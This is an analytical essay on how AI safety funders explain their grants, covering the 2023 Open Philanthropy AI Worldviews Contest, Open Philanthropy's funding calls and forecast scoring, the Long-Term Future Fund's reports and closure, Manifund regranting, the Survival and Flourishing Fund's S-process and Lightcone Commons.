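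### The AI Worldviews Contest

In March 2023 Open Philanthropy offered to pay for criticism of its views on AI. It asked for essays on either how likely artificial general intelligence (AGI) was by 2043, or how likely humans were to lose control of AGI and suffer an existential catastrophe if it arrived by 2070. AGI here meant AI that can do nearly all valuable tasks at about human cost. An anonymous panel of staff would give two-thirds of the weight to whether an essay changed a judge's beliefs and one-third to whether it clarified the concepts involved.

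The panel disclosed its members' starting estimates, which ranged from about 10% to 45% for AGI by 2043 and from about 5% to 50% for catastrophe. Those ranges are more informative than a single official figure. Because members differed by a factor of ten on the size of the risk, it would also be hard to infer the reasons for a grant from the funder's "view".

The contest drew 135 entries and paid $225,000 to six winners.

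| Prize | Winners | Argument |
|---|---|---|
| $50,000 | Basil Halperin, Zachary Mazlish and Trevor Chow | Financial markets don't expect transformative AI within 30 years |
| $50,000 | Quintin Pope | Human evolution is no evidence that AI's abilities will suddenly outrun its alignment |
| $37,500 | David Wheaton | AI is less than 1% likely to become deceptively aligned by default |
| $37,500 | Zach Freitas-Groff | Comparable past events can supply a starting estimate of the risk |
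| $25,000 | Michael Cohen | AI that learns by imitating people is probably safe |
| $25,000 | Alex Bates | Uncertainty about each step changes the overall estimate of the risk |

In *Announcing the Winners of the 2023 Open Philanthropy AI Worldviews Contest*, Schukraft (2023) announced a separate $75,000 award to the Forecasting Research Institute for a tournament on existential risks. He called the tournament the best recent challenge to the funder's views on AI, and disclosed in a footnote that Open Philanthropy had already recommended $6.3 million for the institute's later work.

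One reader asked how much the winning entries had changed views at Open Philanthropy. Schukraft replied that staff opinions varied and that even the judges' views hadn't moved "a ton". He wasn't surprised that the winners were more sceptical of AI risk than the judges, because the judges had wanted the best challenges to their position. Another reader then asked whether any entry had changed a probability or identified a new point of disagreement, as the rules had envisaged. Nobody from Open Philanthropy answered in the thread.

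The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz had published a rebuttal of the essay on markets and couldn't tell what the judges had valued in it. The judges said they found some arguments in the winning essays much more compelling than others, but didn't say which. GiveWell had tracked each suggestion in its own contest, whereas Open Philanthropy told readers only who had won.

Yudkowsky later called it predictable that all the money would go to arguments for longer timelines and lower risk. Schukraft's explanation is partly reasonable, since anyone more worried than most people will hear more arguments for worrying less. But a judge who put AGI by 2043 at 10% could also have used a good argument for a higher figure. Hobbhahn's criticism of Cotra was one such argument, and it was right about algorithmic progress. A commenter listed it among essays that had received too little attention, and it did not win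 a prize.

### Funding calls and portfolio accounts

Texts about a whole set of grants come closer to actual decisions. Open Philanthropy's *Our AI governance grantmaking so far* (2020) explained that staff often avoided backing specific policies because they were unsure whether many goals, such as tighter regulation in the United States and Europe, would make things better or worse. It used an example to show how the risk of harm lowers a grant's expected value. A $1 million grant with a 40% chance of producing 100 units of benefit, and no effect otherwise, is worth 40 units on average, or $25,000 per unit. If it also has a 20% chance of doing 100 units of harm, it is worth only 20 units on average, or $50,000 per unit.

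Staff therefore preferred training for people entering the field, advice to governments, and research on which goals to pursue. A reader can dispute that preference, or predict from it that a campaign for a particular law would struggle to get funding. But staff had no concrete list of goals they favoured, because their views were changing too fast.

Open Philanthropy staff listed 37 grants and roughly estimated how much of each had supported governance. For the 2017 OpenAI grant, they estimated between 35% and 90%, or $10.5 million to $27 million. That range gives readers some idea of what staff thought the grant had paid for, but not of whether it had worked.

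Open Philanthropy's 2025 *Request for Proposals* for technical AI safety research was more specific. It described 21 research areas, and staff expected to spend about $40 million over five months. They starred eight areas as favourites, including experiments on AI systems that only pretend to share their developers' goals. They set a high bar for three others, including entirely new approaches to aligning superintelligence. They also admitted that the list favoured subjects their evaluators already knew and wasn't a ranking of the most important research. These details help applicants and give critics specific judgements to dispute. For example, a researcher who thinks new approaches are the most neglected part of the field can see that the funder disagreed.

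Open Philanthropy's *Request for proposals* on AI governance, which accepted applications until January 2026, shows that funding calls give only limited information. It named six subject areas and the main criteria, including a plausible route to reducing catastrophic risk, a good track record, awareness of what could go wrong and a reasonable budget. Staff looked for applicants who "demonstrate reasoning transparency", but told them not to expect feedback on a first application in most cases. They recommended the Carlsmith and Davidson reports as background on the funder's perspective.

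On 16 October 2024 staff added a note to the call saying that they had received so many strong applications that they had raised the bar, and would now reject some proposals they would previously have invited to the next stage. If two equally good plans to study how governments could verify limits on AI chips met the same criteria, but one was submitted in September 2024 and the other in November, staff might investigate and fund the first and reject the second because they were busier. An outsider who sees the first in the grants database has no way to learn this, and even the second applicant may conclude that the funder disliked the idea.

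Other donors make the outcome even harder to interpret. Open Philanthropy's staff made recommendations to more than 20 philanthropists, who declined most of them, so a project could have the staff's support and still get no money from those donors.

### Scoring the forecasts

Open Philanthropy's investigators may add predictions to the internal writeup of a grant, for example a 70% chance that the grantee will have staff in two more European countries by a certain date. These predictions are the closest thing the funder has to a test of its judgement on individual grants. Prieto (2022) reported in *How Accurate Are Our Predictions?* that staff had made 2,850 predictions by 16 March 2022. Of these, 1,345 were ready to score, and staff had marked 743 of those true or false.

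| Stated probability | Predictions scored | Came true |
|---|---|---|
| 0–20% | 86 | 17% |
| 20–40% | 133 | 33% |
| 40–60% | 251 | 53% |
| 60–80% | 224 | 67% |
| 80–100% | 49 | 80% |

This is reasonably good calibration, except for predictions above 90%, of which only five out of eight came true. After a reader suspected more general overconfidence, Open Philanthropy fitted a line to the results and found a slope probably between 0.77 and just under 1, where 1 would be perfect. The original verdict therefore needed a small correction.

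Calibration isn't enough, though, because someone who says 50% every time can be perfectly calibrated and useless. The Brier score also rewards forecasters for telling likely events from unlikely ones. It is the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, with 1 for an event that happens and 0 for one that doesn't, so lower is better:

- A forecast of 80% for something that happens scores (0.8 − 1)² = 0.04.
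- A forecast of 80% for something that doesn't happen scores (0.8 − 0)² = 0.64.

Always forecasting 50% gives an error score of 0.25, and Open Philanthropy's average was 0.217. Almost none of the remaining error came from poor calibration. Staff weren't much better than chance at telling which events would happen, scoring 0.037 on a measure of that skill that runs from 0 to 0.25. Muehlhauser attributed this to investigators making most forecasts in seconds or minutes, and Prieto wasn't sure that more careful forecasts would be worth the time.

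The sample may also make the forecasters look more accurate than they were, or possibly less. Investigators chose what to predict and usually scored the results themselves. A further 487 predictions were overdue for scoring, mostly because they concerned grants that might be renewed, and those grants may have gone better than average. Another 115 were too vague or too much trouble to assess, or had lapsed for other reasons.

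Some predictions were also poor measures of whether a grant did any good. One published example gave an 80% chance that staff would want to renew the grant, which is a forecast of their own opinion.

GiveWell later did the same exercise on a smaller scale, examining 198 of its 660 grant forecasts from 2021 to 2023. It called its score reasonable but found that it still had a lot of work to do before forecasting was really useful. Open Philanthropy hired someone in August 2023 to lead both its forecasting grants and its internal forecasting. In June 2026, the scoring post on its website still had the figures from March 2022.

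Readers also can't separate out the AI grants. Prieto reported that three-quarters of the focus areas he analysed did better than a Brier score of 0.25, but he didn't identify the areas. About a quarter therefore did no better than if they had predicted 50% every time. Apart from a few examples, the predictions remain in internal writeups, so outsiders can't rescore them or match them to specific grants.

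## The Long-Term Future Fund, from long public reports to closure

The Long-Term Future Fund specialised in grants too small for most foundations, such as six months' pay for someone moving into AI safety research. EA Funds, which ran it, counts more than 820 grants between 2017 and 2026, worth just under $35 million in total, or about $43,000 each on average. That total is less than the single $36 million grant that was funding Redwood in 2026. Like GiveWell, the fund asked the public for money, which gave it a reason to explain its choices that Open Philanthropy didn't have.

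### A new team in 2018

Nick Beckstead of Open Philanthropy ran the fund alone at first and told donors little about what he did with their money. By July 2018, users of the Effective Altruism Forum were complaining about this, and later that year a committee took over. Larks, a forum user who reviewed AI safety charities every year, doubted that more managers would solve the underlying problem. Larks reasoned that a manager in Beckstead's position must already have come across plenty of possible grants, and would have made them if the fund really had a lower bar than Open Philanthropy.

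The new team invited applications from anyone and received nearly 100 in early 2019. In April it recommended 23 grants totalling $923,150. The Centre for Effective Altruism, the charity that then handled the money, still had to check that each grant was legally and practically possible.

### Fourteen long explanations

The committee published reasons for all 23 grants. Whoever was keenest on a grant usually wrote about it, so readers mostly heard from advocates. Some members wrote only a few sentences. One recommended a researcher he had founded a company with. He disclosed the connection and said he learned a lot about AI safety whenever they talked.

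Oliver Habryka, who ran the forum LessWrong, wrote 14 much longer texts, which quoted from the applications and explained his reasoning and doubts. He said he could have offered more defensible arguments for some grants, but had tried to describe what actually drove his decisions. Kulveit later argued that people who explain themselves often give the more defensible arguments instead of their actual reasons.

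His text on Alex Turner, then a third-year doctoral student, is a good example. Turner wanted time to work on "impact measures", which are ways to define how much an AI agent changes its surroundings so that designers can limit those changes. Habryka thought this research very unlikely to make progress on the core problems of alignment, and several researchers he asked agreed. But he admired how Turner worked, and others whose judgement he trusted were excited about the research. Without their support, he wrote, he would probably have recommended a smaller grant or none. He asked readers to treat the grant as an endorsement of Turner's methods, not of the research direction.

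Readers could therefore see that the grant depended on the opinions of people Habryka didn't name, and that he would otherwise have been sceptical. They could also see how his view had changed when he explained a further $220,000 for Turner in the fund's report for 2022 and early 2023. He still disagreed with much of the research programme, but said Turner's results had convinced him that he was at least partly wrong to expect it to produce so little.

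### The fan fiction grant and other targets

The most disputed grant was $28,000 to give about 650 contestants at two mathematics olympiads a copy of *Harry Potter and the Methods of Rationality*, a 2,000-page work of fan fiction by Yudkowsky. Habryka argued that the book teaches people to think better, that olympiad contestants are unusually able and still free to change their plans, and that the organisers could carry the project out. He called the last point the weakest, because he didn't know the applicant, Mikhail Yagudin, and had no strong endorsement of him.

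One critic replied at length that nothing in the report showed this to be among the best ways to spend $28,000 on the long-term future. The critic argued that cheaper books or a free recorded talk by the philosopher Peter Singer could interest contestants in effective altruism, and that winners of a mathematics olympiad were an odd group to choose for lessons in reasoning. Habryka and others answered that they wanted to help able teenagers think more clearly, not to recruit them, and that mathematical skill doesn't guarantee good judgement about large questions.

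Other comments were cruder. One summarised the list as "$28,000 to print hardback copies of fanfiction", $39,000 for "unsuccessful youtube videos", and $20,000 for a burnt-out person to learn to ride a bike. The $20,000 grant was for a former instructor at the Center for Applied Rationality (CFAR), which teaches reasoning skills. The application listed cycling among several personal goals and explained why, but the commenter left out the explanation. A politer critic made the stronger objection that someone with two years' experience in the field should have had more to show. The critic added that CFAR could provide some of the planned outputs itself, and that the fund shouldn't be expected to pay for the others.

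Robert Miles, who explains AI safety on YouTube, made the videos. Habryka had reported about 20,000 views for a typical video on Miles's own channel and often more than 100,000 on another channel, so "unsuccessful" was a strange description even then. Five years later the fund put his typical audience at 100,000 to 200,000. By the commenter's own standard the grant turned out well, though views don't measure whether anyone became more useful to AI safety.

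Habryka's candour also made his recommendations easier to criticise. He had recommended $150,000 for CFAR while warning that its staff had lost interest in their introductory workshops and that it was struggling to attract good people. A commenter quoted both warnings and asked why CFAR should get so much money without conditions. Habryka replied that outsiders seldom know enough to set sensible conditions, and that conditions encourage a grantee to do the minimum and hide problems. He preferred to give the money unconditionally and say what would affect the next grant.

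One reader went through more than 180 comments and found four grants, worth $138,000 (15% of the total), that several people had unresolved doubts about.

### What the comments changed

Some objections disappeared once the people concerned answered them. The critic of the book grant had thought that Yagudin's group promised the prizes before it had any money, so the grant might only have replaced other funding. Yagudin explained that he had only asked the olympiads whether they would accept the books if he found a sponsor. When readers questioned the price of $43 a set, he said this was an upper limit for four hardback volumes and that he now expected to pay $34 to $40 a set for the first contest. Several people thought the size of the gift would put teenagers off, and suggested giving more, thinner volumes or only the beginning of the story. Yagudin had no time to experiment before the first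 contest but promised to consider these suggestions for the second.

Habryka also offered public feedback to applicants he had rejected, and had to correct some of it. He criticised the EA Hotel, which gave people free rooms in Blackpool while they worked on altruistic projects, for seeking press coverage too eagerly. Its founder replied that *The Economist* had approached the hotel, a reporter from *The Times* had turned up at the door, and the hotel had since refused about 20 requests. Habryka marked his criticism as mostly false and said he would probably support a grant in a later round.

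Questions about the process produced the most useful information. Habryka admitted that the team had rejected some good plans because nobody had time to check whether the applicant was competent, which favoured people the team already knew or had heard about. He estimated that checking unknown applicants properly would take another five to ten hours each, or 250 to 500 hours per round. Readers could not have learned this from even long explanations of the 23 successful grants.

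He also disclosed that the fund had a minimum grant of $10,000 because each grant cost roughly $2,000 to process. Commenters found a mistake in that estimate, which he corrected. Another commenter argued that the minimum made no sense even if the estimate was right, since a $5,000 grant that did $50,000 worth of good would justify $2,000 in overheads. By 2023 the fund was making grants as small as $500, though the criticism may not have been the reason.

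The comments had much less effect on the grants themselves. Habryka defended the disputed ones in the discussion and withdrew none. He expected the Centre for Effective Altruism to find one or two of the 23 grants unworkable for logistical reasons, but the thread doesn't show whether readers' objections affected the Centre's checks.

### A warning about the next report

Many readers were delighted with the report. One found it "more transparent and informative than a typical GiveWell report", but thought that making Habryka defend 14 texts against nitpicking and rudeness was "a strong disincentive against producing such reports in the future". Another predicted that such comments would discourage people from becoming grantmakers, even more from publishing their reasons, and most of all from discussing those reasons with readers. Grantees might also refuse to let a fund discuss them in public.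 This is an example of Van Nostrand's tax on legibility, which here fell partly on the grantees, who hadn't chosen to publish anything.

Others disagreed. One commenter argued that people who control so much money need all the criticism they can get, even unfair criticism. Habryka later said that he was happy with the reception and thought the conversations had gone well. He had also defended readers' right to post a gut reaction before they could turn it into a policy proposal.

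The fund's reports got shorter, which its managers attributed to a lack of time. In November 2019, Habryka said other commitments had kept the team from writing in as much detail as before. He listed 15 grants with brief reasons, mostly positive references from people he trusted, and promised to explain his reasoning more fully within weeks. Even these brief reasons were more informative than Open Philanthropy's usual paragraph, because readers could see that a grant rested on references.

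Readers continued to check the details. One pointed out that the summary of a grant for parliamentary work described a fiction project instead, and that another grant was listed as both $23,000 and $20,000. The fund corrected both entries, using the lower amount for the second, but left the stated total at $471,000. The listed grants now add up to $468,000.

### Letting grantees opt out

Asya Bergal, who also worked at Open Philanthropy, became chair of the fund in February 2021. While she was chair, EA Funds announced that applicants no longer had to accept a public report. Several people had said they weren't applying because of the reports. Some worried about future employers, while others wanted money for mental health support and didn't want strangers to know. The fund wanted to be the default source of money for individuals and new organisations, and its representative wrote that "the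 benefits to funding more people outweigh the costs to transparency".

That is a reasonable argument for a $5,000 grant to a student, particularly after the mockery of 2019. But donors wanted to know about more than names. One doubted that paying for individuals' mental health support was the best way to improve the long-term future, and asked how much the fund spent on it. The donor suggested publishing totals by type of grant, which would protect recipients while letting donors decide whether they agreed with the spending. The fund's representative liked the idea but wanted grantees to be able to refuse even that disclosure.

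Donors raised the subject again after the cryptocurrency exchange FTX collapsed in November 2022. Its founder had been one of effective altruism's largest donors. One donor asked whether the fund could now see why people hesitated to give money to funds that didn't say where it went. The interim head of EA Funds had answered an earlier version of this worry by saying that the organisation passed private grants to private funders, and that EA Funds mainly suited donors happy to rely on its managers' judgement. A commenter pointed out that Giving What We Can, a group that advises donors, was recommending such funds to "most people", few of whom could assess the managers. None of the funds' own lists of reasons not to donate mentioned undisclosed grants.

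### Eight times as many grants

Bergal also replaced the fund's three yearly application rounds with permanently open applications. The effect was dramatic.

| | 2020 | March 2022 to March 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Applications | 211 | 878 |
| Grants | 34 | 263 |
| Total | About $1.3 million | About $9.1 million |

The grantmakers typically had three to ten hours a week for this work alongside other jobs, and EA Funds had only one full-time employee, Caleb Parikh. When Bergal announced in 2023 that she would step down, she wrote that the fund had gone from a "lively epistemic forum" to a "solitary grantmaking machine". She had stopped requiring detailed reports and relied on a grants database instead, hoping that managers would still publish explanations voluntarily. In hindsight, she thought it was obvious that they wouldn't do so without encouragement.

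She described a choice between contributing to public knowledge and making more good grants, and she still preferred the second. Linchuan Zhang, another manager, similarly argued that a grantmaker usually does the most good by finding more excellent projects and making sure they succeed, and that his colleagues were extremely busy. Parikh told a forum user that writing reports took time away from grants.

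A rough calculation shows how far they were right. Suppose a detailed writeup takes four hours, including time to agree the wording with the grantee, though Habryka's longest texts may well have taken more. Explaining all 34 grants of 2020 would take 136 hours, and explaining 263 grants would take 1,052. A manager who works five hours a week for 48 weeks has 240 hours a year, so explaining 263 grants would take all the time of more than four managers. Applicants were already waiting too long for an answer, so it would have been unreasonable to ask for that.

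The fund had less time-consuming options, however. Writing a paragraph of reasons for every grant would take about 130 hours, at half an hour each. Writing up a random tenth of the grants, as Jason suggested for funders like this one, would take about 105 hours, at four hours each. Either option would take roughly half the hours that one part-time manager works in a year.

Money wasn't the obstacle either, since even the full 1,052 hours would cost about $105,000 at $100 an hour, or 1.2% of what the fund gave away. A commenter had suggested in 2019 that the fund spend about 5% of its money on staff, partly to coordinate its reports, and Habryka had considered hiring someone half-time to follow up on grants and help write about them. A hired writer would still need some of the managers' time. Readers would get a second-hand account, as they did when Open Philanthropy handed its grant pages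 to other staff, but if the manager had checked it, it would be much better than no account.

A former manager thought the shortage of time was itself dangerous, because managers had a good deal of power but little time or support. After FTX, this person had become sceptical of moving money mainly within existing social circles with so little supervision, and suggested hiring people with more time, even if they had less expertise. Public reports might have provided some of that supervision, but the managers who most needed it were too busy to write them.

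### The last two big reports

The fund published its next two large reports after long gaps. The first covered January 2022 to April 2023, and the second, by Zhang, Parikh and colleagues, covered the 11 months to March 2024.

| Report | Grants covered | Explained at length | Anonymised or withheld |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2019 | 23 | 14 | None |
| November 2019 | 15 | None, but brief reasons for each | None |
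| January 2022 to April 2023 | 327 grantees, by a fund manager's count | At least 10 | 52 withheld ($1.41 million) |
| May 2023 to March 2024 | About 140 | 7 | 25 anonymised ($790,251) and 13 withheld ($529,819) |

The share of grants that the fund explained at length therefore fell from 61% in April 2019 to about 3–5%. Grilo, who had also compared several other funders' word counts, criticised EA Funds for writing so little. A manager replied that the first of these reports ran to 13,000 words. That averages about 40 words for each of the 327 grantees. Grilo asked for a few paragraphs to a page on more grants, or for some evaluations of how past grants had turned out.

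The explanations that did appear were as frank as those of 2019. Parikh supported a $72,827 workshop in Japan run by the AI company Conjecture, although he had concerns about the company's leadership and suspected it might have paid for the event anyway. For these reasons, he cut his estimate of the grant's cost-effectiveness by three-quarters, and admitted that the discount wasn't very reliable. The managers also disclosed that they had since raised their bar for funding, and that 28% of their earlier grants in 2022 would not have met it.

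This report helped at least one applicant get an answer. In it, the managers revealed that they had put on hold about 40% of the grants that met their bar, because they were unsure of their future income. An applicant who read this commented that they had been waiting for about four months and had emailed twice without a reply. A manager then apologised for missing the emails and sent an explanation.

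In the later report, Zhang and colleagues showed how the committee handled disagreement. One manager strongly favoured granting $99,330 to Alignment Ecosystem Development, which maintains websites for newcomers to AI safety, but two others who had looked closely weren't convinced. They worried that the group had taken on too many projects and that poor websites might give newcomers a bad impression of the field. The grant passed in a vote. The fund generally preferred grants that excited one manager to grants that everyone mildly liked, because it thought the first kind were more likely to succeed spectacularly. Donors who disagree with that approach have a reason to give elsewhere.

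Zhang, who had by then joined EA Funds full-time, wrote all seven of the long explanations, and the managers who had investigated the grants reviewed them. He reported his colleagues' doubts and the results of several grants. He also included a complaint from a senior AI safety researcher, who had seen a draft, that he was overrating some research the fund had supported. Zhang said he lacked the technical knowledge to settle the matter. He had picked the grants for their interest and range, and warned that they were probably not typical.

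The report gave each of the other grants a line or two, mostly adapted from the applications, which described the grant's purpose but not the fund's reasons for making it. About 27% of grants were anonymous or missing. The managers stated that the anonymous grants totalled $790,251, but the 25 on the list add up to about $1.01 million, and the managers didn't explain the difference. The largest grant on the list, $275,000 for a platform for research into how language models work, was anonymous.

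That is very different from protecting a student who needs therapy. In the discussion of the previous report, a commenter had proposed strong privacy for small grants and junior researchers but less for large ones. A manager had offered to let donors reserve their money for public grants, and explained why this could matter even if only some donors did it. If 10% of grants are private and donors reserve 80% of the money for public ones, half of what the remaining donors give must go to private grants, and few of them would like that.

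Zhang had become slightly more sceptical of anonymous grants. He suspected that some people now asked for anonymity only because public funding was a nuisance. He thought this was understandable for each person but made it harder for everyone to learn. Another manager disagreed. To make the anonymous grants less opaque, Zhang described one of them, $17,000 for research on the security of new biotechnology. He disclosed that he had relied on two outside advisers more than he would have liked, and that the work carried real risks if done badly. Readers learned a fair amount about the decision without learning the researcher's name, so the fund could have explained more of its private grants this way.

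### Closure and the Transformative AI Fund

In 2026 the managers of the Long-Term Future Fund decided to step back. They explained in *Closing the LTFF, Spending Down Funds, and a New AI Fund* that they believed donors had trusted them personally to use the money as intended, so they thought it right to close the fund rather than hand it to other people. Some of them planned to keep making grants part-time through the AI Risk Mitigation Fund and Lightcone Commons.

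Their explanation fits the fund's history. In 2019 donors could read the reasons for every grant and judge whether the next manager was following them. By 2024 they could do this for only about one grant in twenty and had to trust the managers on the rest. Such trust is hard to transfer to new managers. Giving What We Can's *Our plans for the Risks and Resilience Fund* explains that staff couldn't apply their evaluation of the old fund to its successor because both the team and the scope had changed.

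EA Funds launched the successor, the Transformative AI Fund, with a seed grant of about $1 million. It will mostly support new projects in AI safety and governance, typically with less than $150,000. Its head, Lowe Lundin, works on it full-time, and EA Funds is hiring a second full-time grantmaker. This full-time staffing directly addresses the problem Bergal described.

EA Funds calls the new fund "transparent by default". It has promised a public database of grants and regular reports, quarterly at first. The reports are to include totals by subject and size, an assessment of impact, and "representative" writeups of what the fund supported and why. Private grants will be left out of the database but counted in the totals, much as the donor who worried about mental health grants had proposed. The first report is due by the end of 2026, and EA Funds has asked people to judge the fund by these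 reports rather than by its announcement.

If the staff pick the representative grants at random, readers will learn how the fund usually reasons, whereas picking interesting ones, as Zhang did, would show how it reasons at its best. For now, the staff may be able to explain every grant. At the old fund's average of about $43,000, the seed grant would pay for 23 grants, the same number as in April 2019. At four hours each, one full-time employee could explain them all in less than three weeks.

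## Funders that publish applications or evaluations

The Long-Term Future Fund's managers stopped writing long reports because they had no time. A funder can avoid much of that work by publishing what the applicant has already written. Manifund, which Austin Chen founded in 2023, runs a website where people post applications publicly. It also gives experts regranting budgets of $50,000 to $400,000, lets them choose projects independently, and encourages them to explain their choices in public comments.

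In 2024 Chen estimated that an application contains "like 70% of the context that the grantmaker has". He guessed that at least 80% of applications in effective altruism would be suitable for posting.

### Timaeus and the other 30%

The research group Timaeus began with a Manifund application. In 2023 Jesse Hoogland and colleagues asked for money to find out whether developmental interpretability, the study of how structure forms inside a neural network during training, was worth pursuing. Richardson's *Reviewing AI safety regranting*, Manifund's review of its own grants, reports that four regrantors gave the applicants $143,200.

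One of the four, Evan Hubinger, had mentored Hoogland in a research training programme. Richardson considers this the ideal use of regranting, because donors who trusted Hubinger could benefit from what he knew privately about Hoogland. Readers could assess the research plan themselves but had to rely on Hubinger to know what Hoogland had been like to work with.

The Survival and Flourishing Fund later gave Timaeus $500,000. Hoogland was "pretty sure" that Manifund's support had helped, because other funders could see who was backing the research and why. Richardson thought that Timaeus would probably have received the later money anyway, but that Manifund had let it start several months earlier. He also thought the group's papers had shown that its approach was worthwhile, though he called his views low-confidence and said he wasn't well placed to predict whether the research would succeed.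 His review therefore supports the claim that the grant got the group started early more strongly than the claim that its research makes AI safer.

Chen's 70% is a guess about how much of the information an application contains, not how much of the decision depends on it. The rest of the information includes references, the grantmaker's doubts and the other projects competing for the same budget, any of which can determine whether a project gets funded. If the Long-Term Future Fund had published only Alex Turner's application in 2019, readers would have seen the research plan that Habryka doubted but not the endorsements that persuaded him.

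Regrantors' comments fill some of this gap, and Manifund's *Where regrantors give* collects them:

- Neel Nanda disclosed that he had asked Forethought, which studies how to manage the arrival of superintelligent AI, to apply. He gave it $200,000.
- Joel Becker gave $150,000 to Lyptus Research, a new group in Sydney, and wrote that colleagues had heavily influenced his view of it.
- Gavin Leech gave $97,000 for a film about people gradually losing power to AI. He confirmed the team's claim that its methods cost less than a tenth as much as traditional production.
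- Richard Ngo gave $100,000 to Apart Research, which trains new AI safety researchers. His comment is one sentence long and praises its hands-on approach to outreach.

Ngo gives a reason in the comment, but no reservation and nothing a reader could later check. Even so, regrantors explain a far larger share of their grants than the Long-Term Future Fund did in its last reports. In the funding cycle that began in April 2025, the eight largest projects had 25 backers, counting each regrantor once per project. Manifund quotes comments from 19 of them, who provided about 94% of the roughly $1.1 million involved.

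Across all years, regrantors have made 331 grants to 201 projects, worth $5.1 million in total, or about $15,400 per grant. The list gives amounts and reasons but not results, so readers can't tell from it how many projects succeeded. It also covers only grants that were made, so it doesn't show when a regrantor read an application and decided against it.

### Did public applications change any grants?

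At least one public application attracted money from a reader. Before he became a regrantor, Leech asked for $8,000 to $17,000 to update a guide to AI safety research. Two regrantors gave $9,000. Matt Putz of Open Philanthropy then noticed the proposal in a public forum post, and Open Philanthropy added $5,000. Other donors gave $12,000.

The guide came out in December 2024 and received about half as many upvotes as the previous edition. Leech had also planned a polished version for policymakers but didn't produce it after Open Philanthropy declined to fund it. He put the spare money towards the next edition. Richardson still thought the grant had been a good one, while Nanda, who had helped to fund it, was less sure. Their disagreement is useful to other donors, who rarely hear grantmakers' doubts about their own grants.

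In another grant, Becker and Hubinger gave $37,000 to ChinaTalk, a newsletter and podcast on China and technology that had been running on $35,000 a year. Becker's comment on the grant argued that other philanthropists avoided the subject because they lacked expertise and feared the politics, a claim readers could check. ChinaTalk's audience later grew from 26,000 subscribers to 51,000, but it was already doing well, so the grant may not have caused much of the growth.

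Richardson chose these grants as examples of success, and he reports no case where a reader's objection stopped or reduced one. Publicity brought in more money and may have sped up later grants, but these benefits are different from catching mistakes.

Publication reduces candour most among applicants, who know that rivals, critics and future employers may read what they write. Open Philanthropy's farm animal programme stopped publishing applications partly because applicants left things out. Regrantors also have to discuss people they may work with where those people can read it. Thomas Larsen and Lauren Mangla disclosed connections when they gave to Lightcone Infrastructure, the organisation behind the forum LessWrong, but disclosing a connection is easier than criticising a colleague's project in public.

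### How the S-process combines opinions

The Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) keeps more of its reasoning private. It organises grants mainly on behalf of Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, and gave about $35 million in 2025. SFF asks several "recommenders" to evaluate applications, then uses an algorithm called the S-process to combine their opinions.

Recommenders write a note on each application they evaluate and draw up a marginal value function, which is their estimate of how much good the next dollar would do, given how much money the project already has. This value normally falls as the project gets more money. In a simulation, the recommenders then take turns giving the next slice of money to the project they think would use it best.

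Suppose a funder divides $400,000 equally between two recommenders, Ana and Ben, who spend $50,000 at each turn. These are the values they place on each further $50,000:

| Project | Recommender | First $50,000 | Second | Third | Fourth |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Research lab | Ana | 10 | 8 | 1 | 0 |
| Research lab | Ben | 9 | 7 | 1 | 0 |
| Policy group | Ana | 6 | 5 | 4 | 2 |
| Policy group | Ben | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
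| Newsletter | Ana | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Newsletter | Ben | 6 | 4 | 3 | 1 |

Ana goes first and gives the lab $50,000. Ben values the lab's second $50,000 at 7 and the newsletter's first at 6, so he also pays the lab. Both value any further money for the lab at only 1. Ana therefore spends her remaining $150,000 on the policy group, and Ben spends his on the newsletter. The lab ends up with $100,000 and the other two with $150,000 each. The result is the same if Ben goes first.

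Both recommenders valued the lab's first $50,000 above anything else, but a reader who saw only the final sums might think the lab was the least impressive of the three. Ana thought the newsletter was worthless, but it still got more than the lab because Ben could spend his half as he liked.

A successful criticism can also leave the sums unchanged. If Ben persuaded Ana to halve all her values for the policy group, she would still rather fund the group than give the lab a third $50,000. Every grant would stay the same, so outsiders couldn't tell that she had changed her mind.

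In a real round, funders also draw up value functions for the recommenders, so a recommender they trust more controls more money. According to one announcement by the Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF), recommenders vote on which subjects to discuss and revise their valuations until the end of the last meeting, after which funders can make final adjustments to the grants. SFF has also used AI to suggest improvements to recommenders' notes, based on seven features of notes that had proved useful in the past.

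### What SFF publishes

SFF publishes each recipient, the sum and a brief purpose, such as general support. For 2025, it also breaks down each recommendation by the round's three tracks, Main, Fairness and Freedom. For example, SFF recommended $1,621,000 for the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, of which $1,508,000 came from the Main Track, $42,000 from the Freedom Track and nothing from the Fairness Track. The remaining $71,000 came from a "synthetic mean recommender", apparently an average of the real ones.

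The Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* names nine of the twelve people who made recommendations and says the other three chose to remain anonymous. Two of the three were among the six recommenders in the Main Track. Readers can see which track favoured the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, but not whether all six liked it or one liked it very much. They also can't check the anonymous recommenders for connections to the groups that received money.

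SFF doesn't publish the value functions or the notes, so only the participants can examine the reasoning. This probably makes it easier for recommenders to be blunt about weak applicants. SFF asks recommenders to give some feedback to the organisations they evaluate, so applicants may learn more than the public. The recommenders' discussions can change a grant before it is paid, but the public sees the results only afterwards, so its objections can affect only later rounds.

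Recommenders can still explain their views elsewhere. Mowshowitz, who has taken part in SFF four times, publishes his own guide to nonprofits, *The Big Nonprofits Post*. In *Giving Tuesday* (2026), he wrote that he hadn't had time to renew the guide that season and offered an update on his top picks instead.

### Evaluations for prospective funders

Habryka opened Lightcone Commons in 2026. It adapts the S-process for a wider group of funders, with a round planned every three months. In his launch post, he expected the first round to distribute $15 million to $25 million. The tentative funders included Tallinn, with $10 million if others matched it, and Moskovitz, with about $5 million.

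Funders can choose projects themselves, follow one or more evaluators, or do both. When two funders want the same project, they split the cost in proportion to how much each is giving in the round. Suppose one funder is giving $3 million and would support a project up to $100,000, while another is giving $1 million and would support it up to $150,000. They share the first $100,000 three to one, so the larger funder pays $75,000 and the smaller $25,000. The smaller funder then pays the last $50,000 alone.

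Prospective funders can read every application and nearly every evaluation before committing any money. They can also simulate where their money would go if they followed a particular evaluator. Habryka suggests that funders who don't already trust an evaluator spend about ten hours on evaluations and recorded debates, and that those who want to choose projects themselves spend about 50 hours.

This gives critics more power than they have at Manifund or SFF. A funder who finds an evaluator's reasoning weak can bring in another evaluator or withdraw before the round ends. GiveWell's donors, by contrast, usually read its reasoning after it has made the decision.

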